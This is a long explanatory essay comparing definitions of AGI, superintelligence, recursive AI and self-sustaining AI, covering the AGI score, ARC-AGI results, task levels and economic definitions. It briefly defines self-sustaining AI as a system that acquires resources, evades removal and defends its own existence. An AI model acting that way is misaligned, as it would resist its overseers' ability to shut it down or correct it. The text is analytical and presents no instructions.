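# AGI, superintelligence, recursive AI and self-sustaining AI: four thresholds and how to judge whether they are met

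## The four thresholds and what separates them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence, recursive AI and self-sustaining AI are four thresholds that AI might reach. A threshold here is a stated level of capability or effect at which some judgment, duty or safeguard ought to change. Roughly, AGI matches people across a broad range of mental abilities, and superintelligence far exceeds them. Recursive AI does all of AI research and development by itself. Self-sustaining AI keeps itself running and defends its own existence. Since soon after the field began, people have often talked as if the four would arrive together.

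In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first such machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) leaves out that condition when he quotes the passage in *The Singularity*, but flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* includes it.

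In the argument, general ability, superhuman ability and self-improvement are a single event. The first two come together by definition, because the machine has to be better than everybody at everything. Self-improvement follows because machine design is one of those things. The argument includes no machine that is only about as able as an ordinary adult, and none that is brilliant at designing machines but poor at the rest.

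Good had been merging thresholds for years. In a review of a book on calculating machines, *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (Good, 1951) drew the line between a machine that is a man's intellectual inferior and one that is his superior at the point where it "could do its own programming". *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) included the end of human work in the same explosion. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) then sketched a path from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further percentage of the cost, to one with that of the baby Newton. People would teach that last machine how it was built and ask it to design a better one.

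Good's argument leaves out upkeep. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but designing a machine does not provide the electricity, chips or building it needs. In the 1962 essay, people still run the physical side and give the robots their orders, and the ideal arrangement is one great machine under United Nations control.

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step up needs its own supporting premise, and a disaster or a decision to stop could block any of them. All three levels lie on one scale because Chalmers assumes, for simplicity, that a single measure of intelligence applies to every system. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes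 writers for still using AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably.

### Seven kinds of AI

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, made a wider separation. Most of the paper builds a score for AGI out of tests of human cognition. Near the end, though, the authors list seven kinds of AI that matter strategically, and note that some of them can arrive before or after AGI. Four of the seven are the thresholds at issue here:

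- AGI can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".
- Superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".
- Recursive AI can "independently conduct the entire AI R&D lifecycle" (R&D is research and development), leading to "markedly more advanced AI systems without human input".
- Self-sustaining AI can "autonomously operate indefinitely, acquire resources, and defend its existence".

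Pandemic AI can engineer and produce new pathogens that are infectious and virulent enough to cause a pandemic. Cyberwarfare AI can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and financial systems. Replacement AI does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, which makes human labour economically obsolete.

The words "entire" and "without human input" in the definition of recursive AI set a very high bar. A laboratory where AI does nearly all the research while people choose its direction does not meet it. Such a laboratory may still have recursive self-improvement, the broader process in which AI improves AI and the improved AI speeds up the next improvement. That process comes in degrees. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for cases where AI does much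 of the work under limited human direction, and holds that anyone using the term must specify how much people still do, and where. It also points out that all of this can happen without any single AI rewriting its own code.

The definition of self-sustaining AI doesn't require any particular level of intelligence. A fairly limited system could in principle qualify if it were good at earning money, renting computers and evading removal, while a far more intelligent one would not qualify if it depended on its owner to pay for its computers.

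### The four compared

Five questions bring out the differences between the four definitions in Hendrycks and colleagues.

| | AGI | Superintelligence | Recursive AI | Self-sustaining AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How broad must the abilities be? | Broad across human cognition; physical skills do not count | Virtually all domains of interest | Whatever AI research and development takes | Whatever staying in operation takes |
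| Compared with whom? | A well-educated adult | Humans, by a wide margin | Earlier AI systems, which its products must clearly surpass | Nobody |
| Must it act without people? | No | No | Yes, through the whole research cycle | Yes, indefinitely |
| Is capability enough, or must someone deploy it? | Capability | Capability | Capability, though the proof is a better AI system | Capability, though the proof is a long run unaided |
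| What may it still depend on? | People, power, hardware, money | People, power, hardware, money | Power, chips and money from people, but no human researchers | Unclear: perhaps goods and services it can buy |

The last cell leaves unclear whether a system counts as self-sustaining if it pays for its own electricity but depends on people to run the power station. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has a stricter notion, the self-sufficient AI population, which could carry on if every human were gone.

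Other authors differ most from Hendrycks and colleagues on the second row. Their definitions of AGI use very different reference classes, meaning the people or organisations with which a system is compared. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as a system about as intelligent as one median human (ASI is artificial superintelligence). *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines it as a system that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that last months. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a higher bar for "full" AGI, which performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of the top experts. No human has that kind of intelligence, as the essay concedes. A system could meet the first of these definitions years before the last.

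*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, describes eight definitions of AGI and concludes that the term covers a family of concepts. One of the eight is the automation of all or nearly all AI research and development, so some writers use "AGI" to mean recursive AI or something very close to it. The paper also reports that participants in wargames in 2024 recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

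### Model, system and population

Anyone applying a threshold also has to decide whether to apply it to a model, a system or a population. A model is the trained network, in effect a large file of numbers. A system is a model plus whatever a developer builds around it, such as instructions, a search tool, a store of notes, or permission to run code and spend money. A population is many copies of a system running at once.

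Whether a threshold is met can depend on what is being judged. Hendrycks and colleagues treat web search as a workaround that hides a model's unreliable recall, so a system with search may seem to have an ability that the model inside it lacks. For recursive AI, the thing to judge is often larger than one system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes improvement that runs through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure. Testing a single chatbot would provide little evidence about whether such an arrangement needs the people in it.

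Copies also add abilities that one instance lacks. Keep the Future Human observes that copying a system copies any expertise it has acquired, and more computing power makes each copy run faster. Whether to count the copies as one thing or many is partly a convention. Good wrote in 1962 that the choice is only "a matter of definition" once machines exchange information closely enough.

How much the copies add is uncertain. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, and notes that today's agents are many instances of the same training. On this view, self-amplifying progress needs variety, but near-identical researchers tend to converge on the same tasks. Salvaggio argues this largely by analogy with microphone feedback, which is suggestive but not a measurement. The argument is still a good reason not to count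 a million copies as a million different scientists.

### Capability, deployment and effect

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of a new kind of AI into three stages. The first is capability, when a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that made it. The second is deployment, when the ability is part of widely used products or ways of working. The third is effect, when productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states measurably change. In their example, a forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

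The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing took two to four decades to appear after factories began to adopt electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch), so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the old delays will hold. For recursive AI, the first two stages may nearly coincide, because the laboratory that builds such a system is also its most obvious user and can use it without releasing it to the public.

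Some definitions of AGI use its economic effects rather than its capabilities. METR lists two: an AI that generates $100 billion in profit, and one that brings world economic growth to 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a test because narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions. That seems right for a definition of intelligence, but effects are still the right measure for some purposes. Replacement AI is partly defined by its effects, through a clause about obsolete labour. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to capability, because a dangerous ability can do harm before it is widely used. They would tie labour and education policy to economic effects.

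A rule can also be based on inputs, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. Regulators may find this easier to observe. But the same amount of computation can produce models with quite different abilities, and a developer can design a model to avoid the limit, so Sarma and colleagues accept inputs only as a supplement.

### Thresholds on a continuum

Capability can rise smoothly past these thresholds, without a sudden jump in the technology, because people choose where to draw them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models capability as a single quantity, x, and places AGI at x = 0.50 and superintelligence at x = 0.80. A second quantity, the recursive reproduction number, measures whether gains in capability amplify themselves, much as an epidemic's reproduction number measures whether cases multiply. In the scenario with rapid feedback, capability crosses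 both thresholds in quick succession during the same burst of amplification. Feedback too weak to amplify itself can still accelerate progress meaningfully.

The values 0.50 and 0.80 are illustrative and don't describe any actual system. The model shows that two thresholds with different definitions can still be crossed at almost the same time. Anyone who plans to treat AGI as the warning sign for superintelligence may therefore have little time to respond.

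A single x is also a simplification, one that Chalmers made too. AI's abilities are jagged, far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. AI may therefore never be at human level overall without exceeding it in some areas.

The evidence from late 2026 is uneven in this way. Anthropic's model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code by May, as Salvaggio recounts, which is close to the line Good drew in 1951. In an assessment commissioned by Anthropic, METR estimated in November that the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed about 80% of that acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. AI agents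 did much worse at open-ended research in an experiment that summer. Researchers gave them the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents could build the engineering scaffolding, but they did poorly at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and abandoning failed approaches.

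## Scoring a system against human cognitive abilities

Judging whether such an uneven system is AGI requires deciding how to add up its abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues use an AGI score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. They adapt the kinds of tests psychologists give people for machines, and compare the results with what a well-educated adult can do.

This adult is one person, so a system doesn't need the combined knowledge of all educated people. The standard is still higher than the phrase suggests, and most university graduates would probably fall short of 100%. Full marks in mathematics require multivariable calculus, and full marks for induction require a result in the top tenth of a human population on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. Their 100% represents someone who has mastered everything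 on the list, which a college degree doesn't guarantee.

### The ten abilities

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists who studied how mental abilities relate. Its main tool is factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test usually does well on another, so the two probably draw on a shared ability. The theory has three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow it, and Kevin McGrew, who helped build its modern form, co-wrote the AGI paper.

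*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten abilities in the score back to a list of 16 that McGrew published. Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and bodily movement. They also merge two kinds of knowledge into one and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10% of the total. The table gives the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2025.

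| Ability (10% each) | What the grader tests | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to proofreading long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, understanding other minds, planning, adapting to new rules | 0% | 7% |
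| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images over a short time | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from one session to another | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, and not making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
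| Speed | Reading, writing, arithmetic, reaction times, moving a pointer | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability breaks down into smaller tests, most worth between 1% and 4%. For some of these, the paper gives a cut-off on an existing test. A model earns the full 2% for arithmetic if it scores above 95% on GSM8K, a public set of school word problems, and hasn't memorised the answers. It earns the 1% for adaptation if it makes fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the player has to work out a sorting rule from feedback and then notice when the rule changes.

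Many other tests have only a description and a few examples, and the grader judges the answers by hand. To test storage, a grader might introduce the system to several fictional people, give it 48 hours' worth of other experience, open a new session, and ask which person was the botanist.

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer task descriptions to a fixed dataset because datasets usually cover only part of the ability they are supposed to measure. Task descriptions also let graders switch to better tests as they appear. However, two graders can give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable, which is fine for a research discussion but awkward for anyone who needs a single verdict.

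The score leaves out physical skill, specialist know-how and economic value. A system could reach 100% without being able to fold a shirt or do an experienced tax lawyer's job, and the paper doesn't present the score as a forecast of which jobs AI will automate. The examples are in English, and some of the culture questions centre on the United States.

### Adding up the scores

GPT-5's overall score depends heavily on how its ten ability scores are combined. As percentages of the marks available, they are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their average is 57%, which is the published AGI score. Their median is 50%, midway between the middle two scores of 40 and 60. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one score is zero.

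The three figures differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. In an average, ten extra points in mathematics cancel ten lost points in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a system that scores 90% in total but zero for long-term memory storage, and so would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

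Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total that penalises imbalance. It uses the generalized mean, which raises each score *s* to a power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. It becomes the geometric mean at *p* = 0 (by a separate formula, since the one above would divide by zero) and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, and it approaches the lowest score as *p* goes to minus infinity. Fourati's coherence-based measure is the average of the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of that range.

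| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the original row adds up to. The 16% at *p* = 0 is a bigger oddity, because the true geometric mean is zero. The calculation replaces every zero with one millionth so that a single zero doesn't make the whole result zero. The 16% depends entirely on this substitution, and using a number a thousand times smaller would halve it. The coherence-based measure is much less sensitive to the substitution and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

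The range from −1 to 1 is also a choice, and a harsh one. A system with a true zero on any ability gets nothing from the negative half of the range, so the amnesiac system with a 90% average would score only a little over a third. Fourati supports the measure by comparing GPT-5's scores with its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18% there, closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because a share of puzzles solved and a share of human ability are different quantities, and other benchmarks would have given other matches.

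The choice of formula doesn't change which systems pass. A system with full marks for all ten abilities gets 100% from the ordinary average and from every version of Fourati's formula, and a system that loses even one mark gets less than 100% from all of them. This may be why two readers of the same paper describe it in opposite ways. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, calls the AGI score non-compensatory in spirit, meaning that strengths can't make up for serious weaknesses, while Fourati criticises it for letting them do so. Chojecki is right about the 100% pass mark, but below it the ordinary average does let strengths make up for weaknesses, as Fourati says. The choice of formula therefore matters when someone reports progress or sets a threshold at 80% or 90%.

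### Memory, context windows and search

GPT-5 scores zero for storage even though it can work through a long document. It does this with its context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time. A programmer, for example, can load a whole codebase into the window and ask questions about it. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as working memory and call its use in place of storage a "capability contortion". It takes a lot of computation, it can overload the model's attention, and in their view it fails on tasks where material builds up over days or weeks.

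Hendrycks and colleagues object to search on similar grounds. It hides unreliable recall and doesn't give a model a store of its own experiences that grows as it works. They suggest that real storage might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) in response to those experiences. They therefore turn off external tools when testing for storage and made-up facts, but allow search for questions on current affairs.

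In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), who work on a rival framework developed at Google DeepMind, argue instead for testing the whole system with its built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how a system works inside, so an outsider may be unable to separate the model from the rest. Even if they could, testing the model alone would reveal little about how the product behaves in use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also consists of modules. They admit the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

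The software used to run a model can greatly affect its score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests.

Much of this disagreement is about what the test is for. Someone comparing a model with a human mind has reason to switch its tools off, just as a psychologist takes away a patient's notebook before a memory test. There is reason to leave the tools on when judging what a product could do in the world, just as an employer who wants the work done lets the same person keep the notebook.

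The rules also don't settle how to score a system that writes notes to a file and loads them at the start of the next session. The paper bans external tools, such as internet search, but would accept a memory module that is part of the system. A strict grader could therefore give the note-taking system 0% for storage, while a lenient one could give it several points for remembering a phone number or a shopping list. The sensible course is to run the 48-hour tests with and without the notes and report both results. If notes are a poor substitute for built-in memory, the system should still fail some of the harder tests when it has them, such as recognising a voice it heard two days earlier or applying a procedure somebody taught it the week before.

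### Does a theory of people fit machines?

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes differences between people. It groups abilities whose scores rise and fall together across many test-takers. A language model learns in a very different way, so its scores might group differently.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such groups by treating 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 as if they were people taking 14 tests. In people, a single general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, it accounted for 90%. On four benchmarks, the general factor's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onward, by which time developers had begun to build models that reason at length before answering.

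The last of these groups contains only four models, so the fall could be chance. Part of the 90% may also simply reflect newer models being better at everything. Still, we can't assume that machines share the human pattern, even though it has held up across many tests and populations since 1904.

The theory is still useful as a checklist despite this objection, because memory and reasoning are worth testing in a machine whether or not they go together as they do in people. But the objection does undermine inferring one ability from another. A person who does well on Raven's matrices will probably do well on many other mental tests, so a psychologist can learn a lot from a short test. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that this may not hold for AI, and give this as their reason for weighting reasoning no more heavily than the other nine abilities.

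The same caution applies to using a high score to predict performance outside the test. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that evidence for each step in a chain of reasoning doesn't automatically support the whole chain. A model may do well on legal test questions, and a firm's lawyers may work well with an AI tool, but the first result may not explain or predict the second. Reynolds cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of made-up content because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found such content in more than 17% of queries.

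*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the psychological approach with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so a developer can't drop those on which its model does badly without openly changing the test. The paper also points out a limit of the definition, which treats breadth as coverage of ten areas and doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to unfamiliar conditions.

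Choosing which abilities to test takes judgment, and Burnell and colleagues chose a different list. It includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows), and leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware. They would also give every task to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report the percentage of people whom the system beats on each ability. This would be a firmer comparison with people than the AGI score, which mixes human norms with benchmark cut-offs. But the profiles in their paper are hypothetical, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition mostly don't exist yet.

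### Weights and leaked questions

Hendrycks and colleagues call equal weights one reasonable choice among several. Modest changes to the weights move GPT-5's total by a few points. The total would be 52% if storage counted double and 60% if speed were left out. The weights within each ability are also choices. Transcribing speech is worth 4%, as much as never making up facts and four times as much as planning.

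A bigger change in the weights can change what the score mainly measures. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the total to a single category of sensory and motor abilities. A system with perfect marks for everything else and none in that category would get 50%. But the weights can't affect which systems reach 100%, as long as every ability on the list has some weight. Leaving an ability off the list does affect this, so the exclusion of physical skill matters more to the verdict than the equal weights do.

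Leaked questions are a more serious problem for the pass mark, because they can inflate a system's score. Many of the cut-offs rely on public datasets, whose answers may have been in a model's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues tell graders to rephrase questions or write similar ones, and they keep two sets of Raven's matrices private. Burnell and colleagues go further, proposing that all questions be private and that an independent party check both the tasks and the results.

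Developers can easily train a system for tests of school mathematics and general knowledge. Tests of memory storage are much harder to leak, because a grader can invent a new person or cipher on the day of the test.

### Scores for models from 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the AGI score lists results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses figures from the original paper. Other results for newer models give some idea of which of the ten abilities have changed.

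On-the-spot reasoning has probably improved the most. GPT-5 got no marks for adaptation, which the original paper relates to ARC-AGI-3. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of that benchmark's levels. Like the card-sorting test, ARC-AGI-3 requires working out unstated rules from feedback. GPT-6 Astra also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, which suggests, less directly, that its visual processing is better than GPT-5's.

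Further progress in mathematics can't raise the score, because GPT-5 already had the full 10% for it. Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, would therefore add nothing. The score is defined as how close a system is to a well-educated adult, so ability beyond that level doesn't count.

Long-term storage seems to have changed least. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, Astra invents its own notation to keep track of unfamiliar environments but discards it afterwards instead of building on it in later tasks. That is close to the weakness behind GPT-5's zero for storage, although nobody in the article ran the 48-hour tests. If Astra scored full marks on the other nine abilities but zero on storage, its AGI score would be 90%, and it would not be AGI under this definition.

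## Judging AGI by tasks, learning or economic output

On the AGI score, GPT-6 Astra falls short of AGI as long as it can't keep memories between sessions. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the model's release that he personally believes the company has reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman may mean something else by the term. Three other widely used kinds of definition judge a system by the tasks it can do, by how efficiently it learns, or by the paid work it could take over.

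### Levels of task performance

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, separate how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can handle. A chess program is superhuman but narrow, while the chatbots of 2023 were general but mostly mediocre. Above a zero level for ordinary software such as calculators, the paper sets out five levels:

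| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
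| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's standard on most non-physical tasks. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI overall. They think Competent AGI best matches what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

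Competent AGI can be a much higher bar than "50th percentile" suggests, because the comparison is only with adults who have the relevant skill. If the list of tasks includes contract law and reading X-rays, the system has to match the median lawyer and the median radiologist, and no person can do that across most professions. If the list is mostly everyday tasks, an ordinary adult might pass. The result therefore depends heavily on the list, which Morris and colleagues don't provide. They describe what a good set of tests would need but leave building it to others.

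The word "most" allows a system to fail a minority of tasks and still be Competent AGI, whereas the AGI score requires full marks for every ability. It's unclear whether a system without lasting memory could qualify. Its forgetfulness could count as a few failed tasks among many. But Morris and colleagues also consider the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality, and a grader could reasonably hold that a system hasn't learned a skill if it loses the skill when the session ends.

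It is hard to write a list of tasks that would show a system is AGI. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues reply that passing all five wouldn't show that a system is AGI, though failing some may show that it isn't. Cooking also requires a robot, and most definitions of AGI leave out physical skill. Claims based on task performance usually go wrong because there is no agreed list, so people who want to announce AGI can pick the tasks their system does well.

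### Learning efficiency and ARC-AGI

Even if people agreed on a list of tasks, developers could train their systems for it. The AI researcher François Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. On this view, great skill is weak evidence of intelligence if the system needed enormous practice to acquire it.

Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. The first two versions are visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

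Leading models scored under 1% at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100%, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, recounts, but it did so on an adapted setup. On the standard one it scored 70.3%. Other models show the same kind of gap:

| Model | Standard setup | Best recorded score |
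|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with these changes, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the standard setup.

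The standard setup lets ARC Prize compare different companies' models on equal terms, while the adapted setup is closer to how people play, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. The choice of setup affects the ranking as well as the scores. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup but behind it on best scores.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% to the surrounding software (the "harness"), because preserving a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning is good. Still, engineering can help a great deal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around a freely available Chinese model, compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The system's agents test guesses about each game in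 short bursts of moves, then record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files they can consult later. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to the combination of many design choices.

That score isn't strictly comparable with those in the table, because the competition has its own games and hardware limits. But it makes it harder to apply Chollet's idea of a task for which nobody prepared the system. Each game is new to Frieder's agents, but engineers designed the agents' entire method for games of this type, so some of the apparent learning efficiency may come from the engineers' work.

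"As efficiently as a human" also depends on what one counts. ARC Prize counted moves, and by that measure GPT-6 Astra beat the median person at almost every level. Astra looks less efficient on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, which plots scores against cost. Its best run on the standard setup cost about $26,000. A run with less reasoning per move cost $48,000 and scored only 38.6%, because the model needed more moves. A third measure is how much a system has to read before it can play at all. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and still learn better.

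As the AGI Society points out, ARC Prize itself doesn't treat a perfect score on its tests as proof of AGI. The tests are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. A low score on puzzles that people find easy is good evidence of a gap, but a model that scores high may still have gaps elsewhere. ARC Prize draws a more specific conclusion from Astra's games, that the model turned unfamiliar environments into compact sets of logical rules.

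The typical failure of this approach is to mistake skill at one family of puzzles for general intelligence. In the 2026 competition, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, according to Faisal. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles. The small model's score does not make it more general than the large chatbots of 2025.

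ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027 to test whether AI can come up with original ideas. This may weaken the comparison with ordinary people, which has been the strength of the series. Most people can work out the rules of a small game, but it's less clear how many would pass a test of invention.

### Economic output

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because it measures something society already cares about. It also requires autonomy, whereas Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, so under their scheme a system could be Expert AGI and still work only as a tool.

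The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs, hours of work or wages, and each reading could give a different date for AGI. It also leaves unclear whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI didn't mean to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They place the charter's standard nearest to Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent, which would make it one of the harder definitions to meet.

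Economic value can also be a poor measure of intelligence. Some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear market price. A machine can replace a worker because it is cheaper, without matching the worker's mental abilities, and laws or public objections may keep a machine out of a job it could do. Evidence from the labour market can therefore lead us to overestimate or underestimate a system's abilities.

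Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a narrower economic test in which an AI gets $100,000 and must make $1 million within several months. This test at least has a clear pass mark. Morris and colleagues like its focus on long, complicated tasks in the real world but worry about rewarding a system for profit alone.

Small changes in economic wording can move forecasts by decades. A survey of AI researchers published in 2024 asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and the date for full automation should be no later than 2047. Both questions asked what would be feasible, so slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the 69-year gap.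 Respondents seem to have pictured something different when asked about whole occupations.

The 2047 date is for AI that can do every task more cheaply than people. That is closer to replacement AI than to AGI, though people often cite the date as an AGI forecast. The answers date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Some experts have since moved their forecasts much closer. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports experts who think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. This is a news report, not a survey, so it can't show how typical those experts are.

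### One claim under several definitions

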